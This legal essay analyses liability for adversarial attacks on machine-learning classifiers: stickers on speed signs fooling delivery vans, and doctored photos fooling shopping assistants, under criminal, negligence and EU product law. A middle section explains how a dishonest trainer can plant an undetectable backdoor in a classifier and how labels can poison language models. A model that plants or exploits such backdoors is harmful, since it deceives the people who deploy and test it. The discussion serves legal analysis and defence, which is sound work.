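These laws are less useful against an attack that uses light, such as a canopy on the attacker's own land that casts misleading stripes of sunlight on the road. The canopy damages nobody's property and touches no sign. Germany's Criminal Code has a catch-all for such cases in section 315b, which covers people who damage traffic installations or create obstacles, and also anyone who endangers life, limb or valuable property by a similar and equally dangerous interference.

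Fraud is usually the best fit for doctored pictures. For example, a seller might alter a photograph of a $50 watch so that automated shopping assistants mistake it for a Rolex. Under the UK's Fraud Act 2006, a false representation can be made to a machine, with or without a person at the other end. This matters because the seller can say that the picture shows people exactly what they will get. Germany has a separate offence of computer fraud, which covers making an unlawful gain by feeding incorrect data into a computer. In a 2018 paper, Siva Kumar and colleagues expected US prosecutors to add a charge of wire fraud, meaning fraud by electronic communication, to a hacking charge. A prosecutor would still have to prove that the seller meant to cheat buyers, and one odd-looking photograph wouldn't be enough.

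The criminals described earlier who got past face checks with videos and face-swapping software stole money or issued false invoices, so prosecutors did not need a theory of adversarial examples.

The pedestrian can sue the stranger for the injury. If the stranger wanted vans to hit people, the claim is for an intentional wrong. Otherwise it is for negligence, and the pedestrian must show that a reasonable person would have foreseen the danger and left the sign alone. This is easy to show if the stranger knew about the vans, but harder if the stranger was a graffiti writer who left the number readable and had never heard of sign readers. That excuse should become less convincing as more vehicles use sign readers.

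Victims can also sue under the CFAA, but it offers the pedestrian little help. A claimant must have suffered "damage" or "loss", and Albert and colleagues note that *Van Buren* tied loss to technological harm. Hospital bills may therefore not count, even though the statute lists physical injury among the circumstances that permit a lawsuit. The pedestrian also could not use the CFAA against the developer, because it does not allow claims under it for negligently designed hardware or software.

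### The activist, the researcher and the artist

A privacy activist who wears a patterned shirt to confuse surveillance cameras is doing technically much the same thing as the stranger with the stickers. Calo and colleagues doubted that courts could separate such cases under the CFAA. Physical harm can't separate them, because many altered signs will hurt nobody, and a shoplifter can use make-up to avoid recognition. If stickers on a sign violate the CFAA, make-up worn to avoid recognition by airport security cameras might violate it too.

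Road-sign law doesn't have this problem, because the activist isn't altering a sign. The British hacking offence does, because the activist acts deliberately, without the camera owner's consent, and wants the camera's data to be unreliable. The activist's best defence is probably that choosing a shirt doesn't require a camera owner's permission.

That defence wouldn't help in every setting. The University of Florida team found that repeating patterns can make a vehicle's software misjudge distance by enough to trigger braking. An activist who knew this and walked beside a busy road in a shirt with such a pattern to make cars brake could be liable for a resulting crash, though someone who bought the same shirt because they liked the stripes almost certainly would not be.

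Researchers have more protection than they did in 2018, but much of it is informal. The CFAA has no exemption for research, and *Van Buren* has "eased, but not removed" the concern, according to *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025). Since 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research. The policy's definition, quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ's Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines*, requires researchers to test solely in good faith and in a way designed to avoid harm. But the department can change the policy at any time, and it doesn't stop companies from suing. Albert and colleagues give the example of OpenAI, which told a court that the *New York Times* had "hacked" ChatGPT with deceptive prompts.

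Where the test takes place matters more than the researcher's motive. Uploading altered pictures from one's own account is low-risk after *Van Buren*, and so is putting stickers on a replica sign on a private road. Putting stickers on a real sign that other drivers will pass is dangerous, and good intentions would not excuse it under section 22A.

A stranger might also copy a researcher's published pattern. The nearest American case is *MBTA v. Anderson*, heard in 2008. Boston's transit authority sued students who planned a conference talk on how to ride the subway for free, arguing that the talk itself would be a harmful transmission. The judge thought the statute probably didn't cover giving information to an audience. The case settled, so there is no full ruling.

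An artist who paints a checkerboard mural that happens to make cars brake has committed none of these hacking offences, since they all require some intent, knowledge or recklessness. The only serious claim against the artist would be negligence. An artist can't reasonably be expected to test a mural on every car's software, particularly when an ordinary fence can cause the same error. The claim is stronger if the city writes to say that three cars have braked suddenly in front of the wall and the artist still refuses to let anyone cover it, because the artist has then been warned of the danger. If a crash happened before the letter, the victim probably has no attacker to sue.

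### Cause, identity and money

Proving that the stickers were illegal doesn't prove that they caused the injury. The pedestrian must show that the stickers changed the reading, that the reading changed the van's speed, and that the speed made the difference. The old software and the original camera frames may prove the first two points. The third is a matter of stopping distance:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × braking rate)

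Suppose the van takes half a second to react and then slows by 7 metres per second every second. It stops in about 9 metres from 30 km/h and in about 46 metres from 80 km/h. If the pedestrian stepped out 20 metres ahead, the van would have stopped in time without the stickers. If the pedestrian stepped out 5 metres ahead, the van would have hit them even without the stickers, but at about 27 km/h instead of 80. The stranger would then argue about how much of the injury came from the extra speed.

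The stranger may also blame the delivery company for not checking the reading against a map. That failure could make the company partly responsible, but it wouldn't normally excuse someone who set out to make the van speed. Whether the stranger's act excuses the developer is a separate question of product liability.

Finding the attacker is often the bigger obstacle. An upload at least comes from an account, although the account name may be false and its holder may live abroad. Stickers can't be traced to an account, so the police may never have a suspect and the pedestrian may have no attacker to sue.

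Even a successful lawsuit may bring in little money. Suppose the pedestrian's losses come to €300,000, the police identify the attacker in one case in five, and the pedestrian wins 70% of the resulting lawsuits. If such defendants can pay €20,000 on average, the expected recovery is

0.2 × 0.7 × €20,000 = €2,800

That is less than 1% of the loss. Even if the police caught every attacker, the figure would rise only to €14,000, which is under 5%. Insurance rarely makes up the difference, because liability policies commonly exclude deliberate harm. The stranger with the stickers is therefore probably not insured, though a careless artist may well be.

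A few attackers could pay damages in full. The founder in Calo and colleagues' example has a company, and a large online seller has revenue that a court can seize. But a stranger with stickers can cause more harm than most people could pay for in a lifetime, especially if every van in the fleet passes the same sign. The pedestrian bears whatever loss the stranger cannot pay for, unless the delivery company, the developer or an insurer has to cover it.

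## Operators: does being unable to detect the input excuse them?

The pedestrian is more likely to sue the delivery company than the stranger with the stickers, because the company's name is on the van and it probably has insurance. The company will answer that nobody there could have known about the attack. Its defence runs as follows:

1. The company could not have recognised the sign as manipulated.
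2. Nobody is negligent for failing to do the impossible.
3. So the company was not negligent.

Premise 1 is often true. The company's office received only the number 80, and a prepared attacker can get past most automatic detectors. Premise 2 is good law. Selbst (2020) writes in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* that "negligence will never demand the impossible".

But the two premises show only that the company wasn't negligent in failing to recognise the attack. It may still have been negligent in some other way, unless it had no reasonable way to prevent the injury without recognising the attack. Most of the disagreement is about that last premise, which the company's argument leaves unstated.

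### Duty, breach and foreseeability

Lawyers usually divide a negligence claim into duty, breach, causation and injury. The victim must show that the claim is more likely than not to be true, according to a Lawfare article on AI liability. The delivery company owes other people on the road a duty of reasonable care and is unlikely to deny it. The van's records and its stopping distance bear on causation. That leaves breach, which means taking less care than a reasonable company would have.

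A company doesn't breach its duty by ignoring a danger it could not reasonably have foreseen. According to Selbst, however, courts require the kind of harm, the risk and the victim to be foreseeable, but not the exact way the harm came about. A company that lets a sign reader control its vans can foresee, even if it never thought of stickers, that the reader will sometimes report too high a limit and that a van may then hit someone.

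The delivery company may object that a stranger's deliberate act is different from dirt on a sign. American law allows a court to find conduct careless because it foreseeably gives someone else an opportunity to do wrong. English courts are more reluctant to hold one person responsible for another's deliberate wrongdoing, but the company was itself driving the van, which is more than failing to stop the stranger.

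In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand described breach with an inequality. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of the loss. Suppose the company could check every reading against a map for €5,000 a year across its fleet. If stickers would cause a serious crash once in 1,000 years, with a loss of €300,000, then P × L is only €300 a year, and the company could reasonably skip the check.

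But the check also catches ordinary misreadings. If these would cause a similar crash once in 40 years, they add €7,500 a year, bringing the total to €7,800. Leaving out the check is now careless, even though the stickers alone would not have justified it. The company could argue that it only had to guard against ordinary misreadings, and that this crash had a different cause. That argument is weak because the map check guards against vans speeding on a wrong reading, which is what happened. Courts rarely have figures this neat, and nobody knows how often such attacks will occur.

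### Preventing harm without recognising an attack

A company that worries about adversarial examples might look for a more robust classifier. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies should change the system around the classifier instead. They compare the expected cost of errors per input in the two cases:

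ordinary classifier: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp

robust classifier: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z)

Here A is the ordinary classifier's accuracy, z the accuracy that the robust one gives up, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs cₙ, and an error caused by an attack costs cₐ. The model assumes that every attack fools the ordinary classifier, while the robust one handles attacks as well as it handles anything else. Setting the two costs equal gives the largest loss of accuracy that is worth accepting:

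z = cₐpA / (cₐp + cₙ(1 − p))

If both kinds of error cost the same, this simplifies to z = pA. In Raff and colleagues' example, an ordinary classifier is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, so a robust classifier is worth having only if it is at least 94.05% accurate. For the vans, suppose one reading in a million is an attack and an attack costs 1,000 times as much as an ordinary error. The company should then give up at most about 0.1 percentage points of accuracy for robustness. Robust classifiers are usually less accurate than ordinary ones, and according to Raff and colleagues, training them takes 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation.

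These are only the company's own costs, though, and a court would also count the pedestrian's injuries in full. The result depends heavily on p, which is a guess. The model is more useful for showing why a company might reasonably keep an ordinary classifier than for showing that the company did enough.

Raff and colleagues recommend adding human-written rules, requiring a second form of proof, auditing results and having people approve important changes. In the Shanghai tax fraud, criminals fed videos of faces to an identity platform. Raff and colleagues would have required people to register in person and receive a cryptographic key, so the platform could have stopped the fraud without recognising the videos as fake.

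A map is the obvious second source for the vans. Stickers on a sign don't change the limit stored in the map, so an attacker would have to tamper with the map too, or find a street where it is blank or out of date. The company also has to decide what a van does when the map and the camera's reading of the sign differ. If the van always follows the lower limit, someone could put stickers on a motorway sign to make vans slow down suddenly. It would be safer to keep the current speed or reduce it gradually.

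The company can also limit the effect of a single reading. For example, it can keep a van from going above 50 km/h until a second sign, the map or the driver confirms the higher limit. With the braking figures used earlier, if a pedestrian stepped out 20 metres ahead, a van travelling at 80 km/h would hit them at about 69 km/h, while a van travelling at 50 km/h would hit them at about 11 km/h. However, vans would take a little longer to reach full speed on fast roads.

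A second camera with its own classifier protects less than one might expect, because perturbations often transfer between models. Radar can't read a number on a sign, but it measures distance without matching two pictures, so it might help against the striped patterns that make a pair of cameras misjudge distance.

Human review works badly when people see only the inputs that the classifier selects. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical tax authority whose auditors check only the returns that a classifier flags as possible fraud. Someone who makes a fraudulent return look honest to the classifier avoids the auditors. It would be better for auditors to check every refund above a certain amount, whatever the classifier's output.

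Reviewers also have limits. Htin questions regulators' instinct to rely on a human overseer in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*. Selbst describes doctors who ignore warnings because a program gives too many, and drivers who can't take back control in time after a long spell of doing nothing. When an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. If a delivery company assigns one employee to watch 300 vans, that employee can do little to prevent accidents but could still be blamed for them.

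Random audits can find common errors. If staff check 3,000 randomly chosen readings and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that fewer than one reading in 1,000 is wrong. To show that errors are rarer than one in a million, they would have to check about three million.

Raff and colleagues acknowledge that safeguards cost money and annoy users. They also think some companies need robust classifiers, especially when attackers can buy the product and take it apart. Researchers did this with Cylance's antivirus program and found text that, when added to a malicious file, made the program trust it. An attacker can take a sign reader apart too, but that doesn't help against a map check or speed limit that operates outside the reader.

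### Care before the attack and after a warning

The company's duty of care began when it chose the sign reader, but its defence focuses on the moment the van read the sign. Users can be at fault for careless use of a system that someone else trained, according to Lawfare's article. A careful buyer would ask how the developer tested the sign reader against attacks, whether those attacks were adaptive, how long updates will continue and which camera frames the van keeps.

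The company can do some testing itself, for example by driving a van past altered signs on a private road, but this will miss a lot. When one commercial car's stop-sign function was tested, four attack set-ups failed and two always worked. A buyer who had tried only those four would have missed the two that worked. A clean test result is therefore some evidence that the company took care, but little evidence that the sign reader is secure.

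Much of the technical work of defending a classifier is outside the delivery company's control. Gupta and Dasgupta's *Who is Responsible for Adversarial Defense?* (2021) divides this work among engineering roles. Data scientists retrain the model, system developers clean up inputs before they reach the model, and network specialists protect the connections. Gupta and Dasgupta found most defences other than cleaning up inputs unsuitable for a system already in use. A court shouldn't blame a delivery company for failing to retrain a classifier it bought as a sealed unit, but it can still ask why the company bought a unit with no map check.

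The company may also argue, with some truth, that it did what everyone else in the industry does. Raff and colleagues cite a survey of 28 companies in which only six were ready to assign staff to building robust models. Common practice is evidence of reasonable care, but a court can still find it inadequate. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. The court held the owners responsible although most tugs had no radio, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap precaution.

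A warning changes what a reasonable company would do. Suppose a driver reports on Monday that a van sped up at a particular sign, and another van hits someone there on Thursday. By then the company could have sent its vans down another street, capped their speed or turned off the link between the sign reader and the speed control. It didn't need to know whether the cause was an attack, a fault or dirt. If the crash had happened ten minutes after the report, the company would have a much better excuse.

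### Backdoors that no test can find

The company can reply that some weaknesses escape even careful testing. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove this mathematically for one type in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm plants a backdoor, then secretly sells applicants advice on which small details to change so that the bank will approve the loan. The bank tests the classifier and finds nothing wrong.

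One way to build the backdoor uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that a program can easily check. The firm adds such a program to the classifier to check whether certain small details of each application are a valid signature for the rest. The classifier approves the loan if the signature is valid and otherwise gives its ordinary answer.

Suppose one in 2¹²⁸ combinations of those details is a valid signature. A bank that tried a billion random applications every second for a century would have about one chance in 10²⁰ of finding one. Choosing the applications cleverly doesn't help either, if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on them. This construction works with any classifier. An expert who reads the code may notice the signature check, but still can't produce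 an input that triggers it.

A stronger construction stays hidden even from someone who has the classifier's weights and training data. The firm trains the classifier exactly as agreed, but replaces the random numbers used at the start with specially chosen ones that look random. To tell the difference, the bank would have to solve problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are too hard for any practical computer. But the proof covers only simple networks with one hidden layer, while commercial image classifiers have many.

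These results also weaken any certificate of robustness. Even if a training method produced classifiers with no adversarial examples, a dishonest firm could use an undetectable backdoor for that method to supply a classifier in which every input has an adversarial example. A buyer who doesn't trust the developer therefore can't rely on testing alone.

This helps the delivery company less than it appears to, because the backdoor requires a dishonest trainer with a secret key, whereas the stickers exploit a weakness that arises in ordinary training. The developer can look for that weakness by attacking its own product. If someone at the developer did plant a backdoor, the delivery company has a strong excuse for not finding it, and the pedestrian has a strong claim against that person.

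Not every planted backdoor can be hidden this well. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence training only through the labels of the examples. The training procedure has to learn the secret rule from those examples, so anyone with access to the model and the same number of labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't install it this way. Kaneko found the same pattern in experiments on four language models.

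However, the defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and the delivery company has none before the first attack. Kaneko's proof is also about working out the secret rule, which is a different task from noticing that a backdoor exists. It is more useful to an investigator after several attacks than to a buyer.

Operators can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. In one of their examples, a program adds numbers but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add x and y safely, a user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. The u cancels out. All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³), so the most common result over many repetitions is almost certainly correct,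 even though the user never learns which inputs were bad.

For classifiers, the proofs require the true answers to follow certain mathematical patterns, such as lying close to a linear function. Nobody has shown that road signs do, so the delivery company can't yet rely on this method for its sign reader. But the example shows that "we could not detect it" does not imply "we could not prevent it", even when cryptography guarantees the first. A map check is a simpler example, because it works whether stickers, dirt or a backdoor produced the 80.

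### Is it careless to use a product that can be fooled?

The pedestrian could argue that it was careless to let a classifier control a van's speed at all, because researchers have known for more than a decade that classifiers can be fooled. Taken literally, this argument would in effect make every company that used an image classifier strictly liable for every successful attack, because every known image classifier can be fooled.

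Selbst worries that the victim may instead have no claim against anyone who used the product. Suppose an AI tool diagnoses a rare disease that the doctor had not considered. If the tool finds patterns that people can't see, the doctor has no principled basis for accepting or rejecting the diagnosis. Whether the doctor acted reasonably then depends on the decision to use the tool. If that decision was reasonable, Selbst argues, a court can't fault the doctor for missing an error that no human could detect. AI tools might reduce injuries while leaving the remaining victims without compensation. Selbst regards this as a failure of negligence law and suggests, at a minimum, legislation requiring AI that people can interpret and inspect.

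The argument applies less well to the van than to the doctor. Selbst separates tools that go beyond human abilities from tools that copy them, and puts vehicle vision systems among those that copy them, because people can check whether a crosswalk is really there. Anyone who looks at the stickered sign can see that it says 30. The delivery company could tell right answers from wrong ones if it had a person at the right place and time. The company itself also chose to use the sign reader, so a court can examine that choice directly.

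In a separate discussion of adversarial examples, Selbst asks whether a doctor should be liable if someone hacks an AI tool so that it reads a malignant mole as benign. Selbst leaves the question open because research on AI security was too new in 2020 to show what reasonable care would require. Operators now have a weaker excuse, since a company buying a sign reader in 2026 can find years of published attacks on traffic signs. The company can still point out that most of those attacks failed against commercial cars.

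Lior (2024) is more optimistic about the courts, arguing in *Holding AI Accountable* that tort law, the law of civil wrongs, is flexible and has always coped with new technology. Selbst accepts that tort law usually adapts but doubts that it will do so quickly with AI, because companies keep their failures secret, the products change fast, and lessons from one setting may not apply in another. For adversarial examples, the secrecy is only partial, since researchers publish general methods while developers keep their own products' test results private.

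*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that AI systems are opaque because developers chose accuracy and efficiency over predictability, so courts should relax the requirement of foreseeability in the victim's favour when deciding whether a duty exists. Courts would still examine breach and causation case by case. This would help the pedestrian more against the developer than against the delivery company, which only chose among finished products and whose duty is not in doubt.

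Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, proposes a test under which an algorithm would count as negligent if it caused injuries more often than all humans and AI systems doing the same activity, taken together. Suppose human and AI drivers together injure someone once every 10 million kilometres on average. If the vans do so once every 12 million, they would pass, even if a cheap map check would have prevented this particular injury. The test is a sensible way to decide whether a technology belongs on the road, but it would excuse a company that omitted an obvious precaution from an otherwise safe product.

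Whether an operator is to blame therefore depends on how it uses the classifier. A company can reasonably use a classifier that attackers can fool, yet still be careless if it lets a single output fully control a van. How much protection is reasonable depends on the harm a wrong output can cause. A photo app that might mislabel a dog needs far less protection than a van that might speed up near pedestrians.

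### Deployers' duties under the EU AI Act

*Article 26* of the EU's AI Act will impose duties on deployers of high-risk AI systems, meaning the people or organisations that use them under their own authority. Deployers will have to take measures to ensure that they follow the instructions for use, and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024) also lists duties to monitor the system, ensure the quality of its data, and inform others and suspend use if a risk appears.

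None of these duties requires the deployer to recognise an attack. A hospital that notices a series of strange results has to act on the risk, whatever the cause. Meeting these duties isn't a complete defence, because Article 26 leaves a deployer's other legal obligations in place.

The duties don't apply yet. They begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as many medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, set these dates. One of its recitals also envisages limiting some of the Act's requirements where product legislation already gives equal or better protection, so fewer of them may apply to medical devices.

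The delivery company will probably not have to follow Article 26 for its sign reader, because the Act leaves motor vehicles largely to the EU's separate rules on vehicle approval. National negligence law will therefore matter more to the pedestrian, at least for claims that depend on the company's fault.

### The delivery company, the car owner and the hospital

For the delivery company, small changes in the facts can reverse the result:

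| What happened | Was the company probably negligent? |
|---|---|
| The van's map showed 30, but the company had switched off the comparison | Yes, because it had the right answer and ignored it |
| The van had no map check or speed cap, although both were cheap | Probably |
| A driver had reported the sign three days earlier, and the company did nothing | Yes |
| The van checked its map, but the street was too new to be on it, and a 50 km/h cap was in force | Probably not |
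| Someone at the developer had planted a backdoor, and the van had sensible checks that failed for another reason | Probably not |

In all five rows, nobody at the company could have recognised the attack at the time, so that fact alone can't decide whether the company is liable. It matters most when the company had taken the other reasonable precautions. Even then, the company may have to pay under rules that don't require fault.

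A private car owner can't negotiate with the developer, add a map check or run tests on a private road, so it would be unreasonable to expect much more of the owner than installing safety updates, responding to recalls and following the manual. Article 26 doesn't change this, because the definition of a deployer in Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* excludes personal, non-professional use.

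But an owner who is at the wheel and responsible for the driving can see the road. A car accelerating at 2 metres per second squared takes about seven seconds to go from 30 to 80 km/h, so an attentive driver has time to notice that something is wrong and brake, even without knowing anything about adversarial examples. Failing to do so would usually be negligent. Selbst points out that courts could be more lenient if people in general can't stay alert while a machine does most of the task. If the car legally drives itself and the owner is only a passenger, there may be nothing the owner should have done.

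A hospital is in a stronger position than a car owner, but it faces a harder problem than the delivery company because a doctor can't check a classifier's answer as easily as a driver can read a speed limit sign. Suppose someone alters a photograph of a malignant mole so that the hospital's classifier labels it benign. If the mole looked ordinary to a competent specialist, the doctor was probably not negligent in accepting the result. If it looked suspicious enough for a biopsy, the classifier's answer is a poor excuse for not doing one.

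The hospital had already chosen the tool and decided which patients would see a doctor, and it controls the network that carries the photographs. Gupta and Dasgupta observe that an intruder who controls the network or the server may not need a perturbation, because they can replace the input or change the answer. Ordinary computer security is therefore part of the hospital's duty. Raff and colleagues recommend digital signatures to protect training data from tampering, and a camera could sign each patient's photograph in the same way. The signature would reveal any later change to the file, however small, but not something drawn on the skin before the photograph was taken.

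Raff and colleagues also report that hospitals don't yet seem to suffer from adversarial attacks. Criminals earn more from ransomware, and someone who can alter a medical image unnoticed could more easily alter the patient's record. The hospital can use this to argue that it didn't need a special defence against perturbations, but not to justify sending patients home based on one computer reading, with no follow-up appointment. Such tools also make ordinary mistakes, and a second examination a few weeks later could catch a missed cancer whether or not anyone had tampered with the photograph.

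## Developers in the European Union: when a classifier that can be fooled is a defective product

The pedestrian's claim against the delivery company depends on how careful the company was. A claim against the developer of the sign reader can succeed even if the developer took every reasonable care, because EU product liability is strict and depends on whether the product was defective. Arguing that nobody could have spotted the stickers therefore helps the developer only if it shows that the product was not defective or establishes one of a few listed defences.

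### Which products fall under the new rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 product liability rules and covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The first published version had 9 December, which would have left products sold on that day outside both sets of rules. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected the date.

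The date applies to each van separately. A van sold in 2025 stays under the 1985 rules even if it hits someone in 2030, unless a later change is big enough to make it legally a new product. *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, by the law firm Jones Day, notes that a software update can be such a change.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass the national laws that put the directive into effect. Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had adopted theirs by mid-August, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that the German parliament passed its law on 8 October, while Austria still had only a ministry's draft on 4 December. Sweden will probably be about three weeks late, since a notice from its parliament, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (Sveriges riksdag, 2026), gives 1 January 2027 as the proposed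 start date.

In a country that misses the deadline, the pedestrian can't simply invoke the directive against a private company. The court would apply the old national law, reading it in line with the directive as far as the wording allows.

### The classifier as a product

Article 4 of the adopted text, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), defines software as a product, which lawyers had disputed under the old rules. Recital 13, one of the numbered explanations that help courts interpret the articles, treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers, whether their software runs inside a device or in the cloud.

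The sign reader is therefore both a product and a component of the van. If it is defective and makes the van defective too, the pedestrian can sue the reader's developer, the van's manufacturer or both, and each is liable for the full amount. If a manufacturer is based outside the EU, the pedestrian can also sue the importer. A volunteer who publishes a free vision model outside any business isn't liable, but a company that builds the model into a commercial sign reader is.

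Only people can claim, not companies, and Article 6 limits their claims to death, injury, damaged property and lost data. Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, but property used exclusively for business doesn't count. The pedestrian can therefore claim for hospital bills and a broken phone, but the delivery company can't claim for its dented van. A shopper who overpays because a doctored photograph misled a shopping assistant can't claim under the directive either, because it doesn't cover purely financial losses.

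The AI assistants that mistook a dangerous drug for a prenatal supplement are a harder case. The harm would be physical, but recital 13 excludes information from the definition of a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product, although its health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. An assistant's developer could argue that the assistant's answer is also information. But the assistant's software failed to recognise a picture, which looks much more like a malfunction than a newspaper printing what its columnist wrote. The van case doesn't raise this problem because the output of the van's reader directly affects its speed.

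### How much safety people may expect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The test is what the public at large is entitled to expect, not what a particular developer or pedestrian expected.

The outcome depends largely on how the pedestrian describes the defect. If the complaint is that stickers can fool the classifier, the developer will answer that perturbations can fool every known image classifier, so nobody is entitled to expect one that can't be fooled.

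The pedestrian's stronger argument is that a single reading can make a van accelerate to 80 in a 30 zone, with no map check or speed cap. A court can accept this without finding every classifier on the market defective, and the developer can't reply that a safer product is impossible. The argument is also closer to what ordinary people expect. Few have a view on robust accuracy, but most would be shocked that some stickers can make a van accelerate towards a crossing.

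But this description may point to a different defendant. Suppose the developer sold the reader to show the speed limit on the dashboard, and the van's manufacturer connected it to the speed control. Under Article 11(1)(f), the developer is then not liable if it proves that the defect lies in the van's design.

Article 7 also lists circumstances that a court must consider. One is reasonably foreseeable use, which for a sign reader includes passing signs with graffiti, dirt and stickers on them. Another is whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so. This applies to a sign reader sold to keep vans within the speed limit, but not to one sold only to save drivers effort. In the developer's favour, the release of a more robust classifier doesn't by itself make an older one defective.

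A warning in the manual doesn't protect the developer from liability. The pedestrian never saw the manual, and under recital 31 a manufacturer can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect.

Comparison with rival products may be the most useful evidence. In the tests of four commercial cars described earlier, published attacks fooled only one car's stop-sign function. A developer can fairly argue that its sign reader offers the expected safety if it resists the same attacks as competing products, but will find it much harder to defend one that is fooled by a published attack its rivals withstand. Recital 30 allows a court to treat a product as defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Every copy of a software version has the same weights, so one successful claim could also help later victims.

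### Safety requirements in the AI Act and UN Regulation 155

Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act mentions adversarial examples by name. As quoted in *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024), it requires high-risk AI systems to withstand outsiders' attempts to alter their outputs, and developers to address weaknesses that include "inputs designed to cause the model to make a mistake".

*Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024) separates this duty from the one in Article 15(4), which concerns errors and faults. Nolte, Rateike and Finck make a similar distinction in a 2025 legal analysis. The Act places what machine-learning researchers call adversarial robustness under "cybersecurity" and uses "robustness" to mean coping with problems that nobody caused on purpose. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), however, applies "robustness" to deliberate attacks too, but likewise takes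 Article 15 to concern how a deployed system behaves when someone interferes with it.

It is unclear how much resistance Article 15 requires. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) criticises the article for setting general aims without metrics or thresholds, and finds it uncertain how much detail the planned technical standards will add. For example, Article 15 gives no way to tell whether an image classifier passes if its robust accuracy is 40% against changes of 8 steps per pixel value. Recital 74 of the Act, reproduced in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), refers to the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which is still poor for image classifiers. A developer that tests its product with adaptive attacks, limits the effect of errors and reports the remaining weakness in the instructions for use may well comply even though some attacks succeed.

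Like the deployers' duties, this duty has been postponed, and it starts in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Until then, nobody can show that a developer has breached it.

Article 15, like the deployers' duties, has little direct effect on the van, which falls mainly under vehicle-approval law. The main cybersecurity text in that law is UN Regulation 155, which has applied to all new cars and vans in the EU since July 2024. It requires the manufacturer to assess the risks to each type of vehicle, take measures to detect and prevent attacks, and make it possible to analyse an attack afterwards.

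The regulation's list of threats doesn't mention adversarial examples, but it does include manipulating the information a sensor collects, such as by using a magnet to mislead a sensor on the gearbox. The pedestrian could argue that stickers do the same to a camera. The developer could reply that using the magnet involves tampering with the vehicle, which the stranger never touches. But the list isn't exhaustive, and a manufacturer that assessed the risks to a camera-controlled van in 2026 without considering altered signs would have trouble explaining why.

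### What the pedestrian has to prove

The pedestrian must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, although the companies hold most of the evidence. Article 9 therefore lets claimants demand relevant evidence from the defendant once they have shown that their claim is plausible. For the sign reader, that could include the developer's attack tests and the version of the software that was running. Under recital 42, the evidence can include new documents that the defendant has to compile from its data. The court must limit the disclosure to what is proportionate and can protect trade secrets such as the classifier's weights.

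This works only for evidence that the defendant has. If the pedestrian sues the developer but the delivery company holds the camera frames, national rules about third parties determine whether the pedestrian can get them. If the camera has recorded over the frames, nobody can disclose them.

Article 10 helps with missing proof. A court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations, although the developer may then prove otherwise:

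- the defendant fails to disclose evidence as required;
- the claimant shows that the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against this kind of harm;
- the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage, during reasonably foreseeable use or under ordinary circumstances;
- despite disclosure, the claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving the defect, but shows that a defect is likely.

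Recital 46 extends the rule on safety requirements to products that can't log information as the law requires. If the van recorded nothing for investigators to analyse, that might therefore help the pedestrian's case.

The standard example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. A van that accelerates to 80 past a sign plainly showing 30 looks similar. The developer will object that stickers aren't ordinary circumstances, and that under recital 46 the presumption of defectiveness applies only when the defect's existence is undisputed. The directive doesn't define an obvious malfunction, and Jones Day notes that Sweden's draft appears to allow the presumption even when the defendant disputes the malfunction.

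The rule on excessive difficulties is more promising for the pedestrian. Recital 48 lists machine learning as a source of complexity, and the claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. Records that this reader reported 80 at the stickered sign, while vans with another reader reported 30 there, might be enough to show that a defect is likely.

But no presumption can settle how much safety the public may expect. Suppose the frames survive, an expert replays them, and everyone agrees that the stickers caused the reading. No technical difficulty remains, but the court still has to decide whether a sign reader should withstand such stickers.

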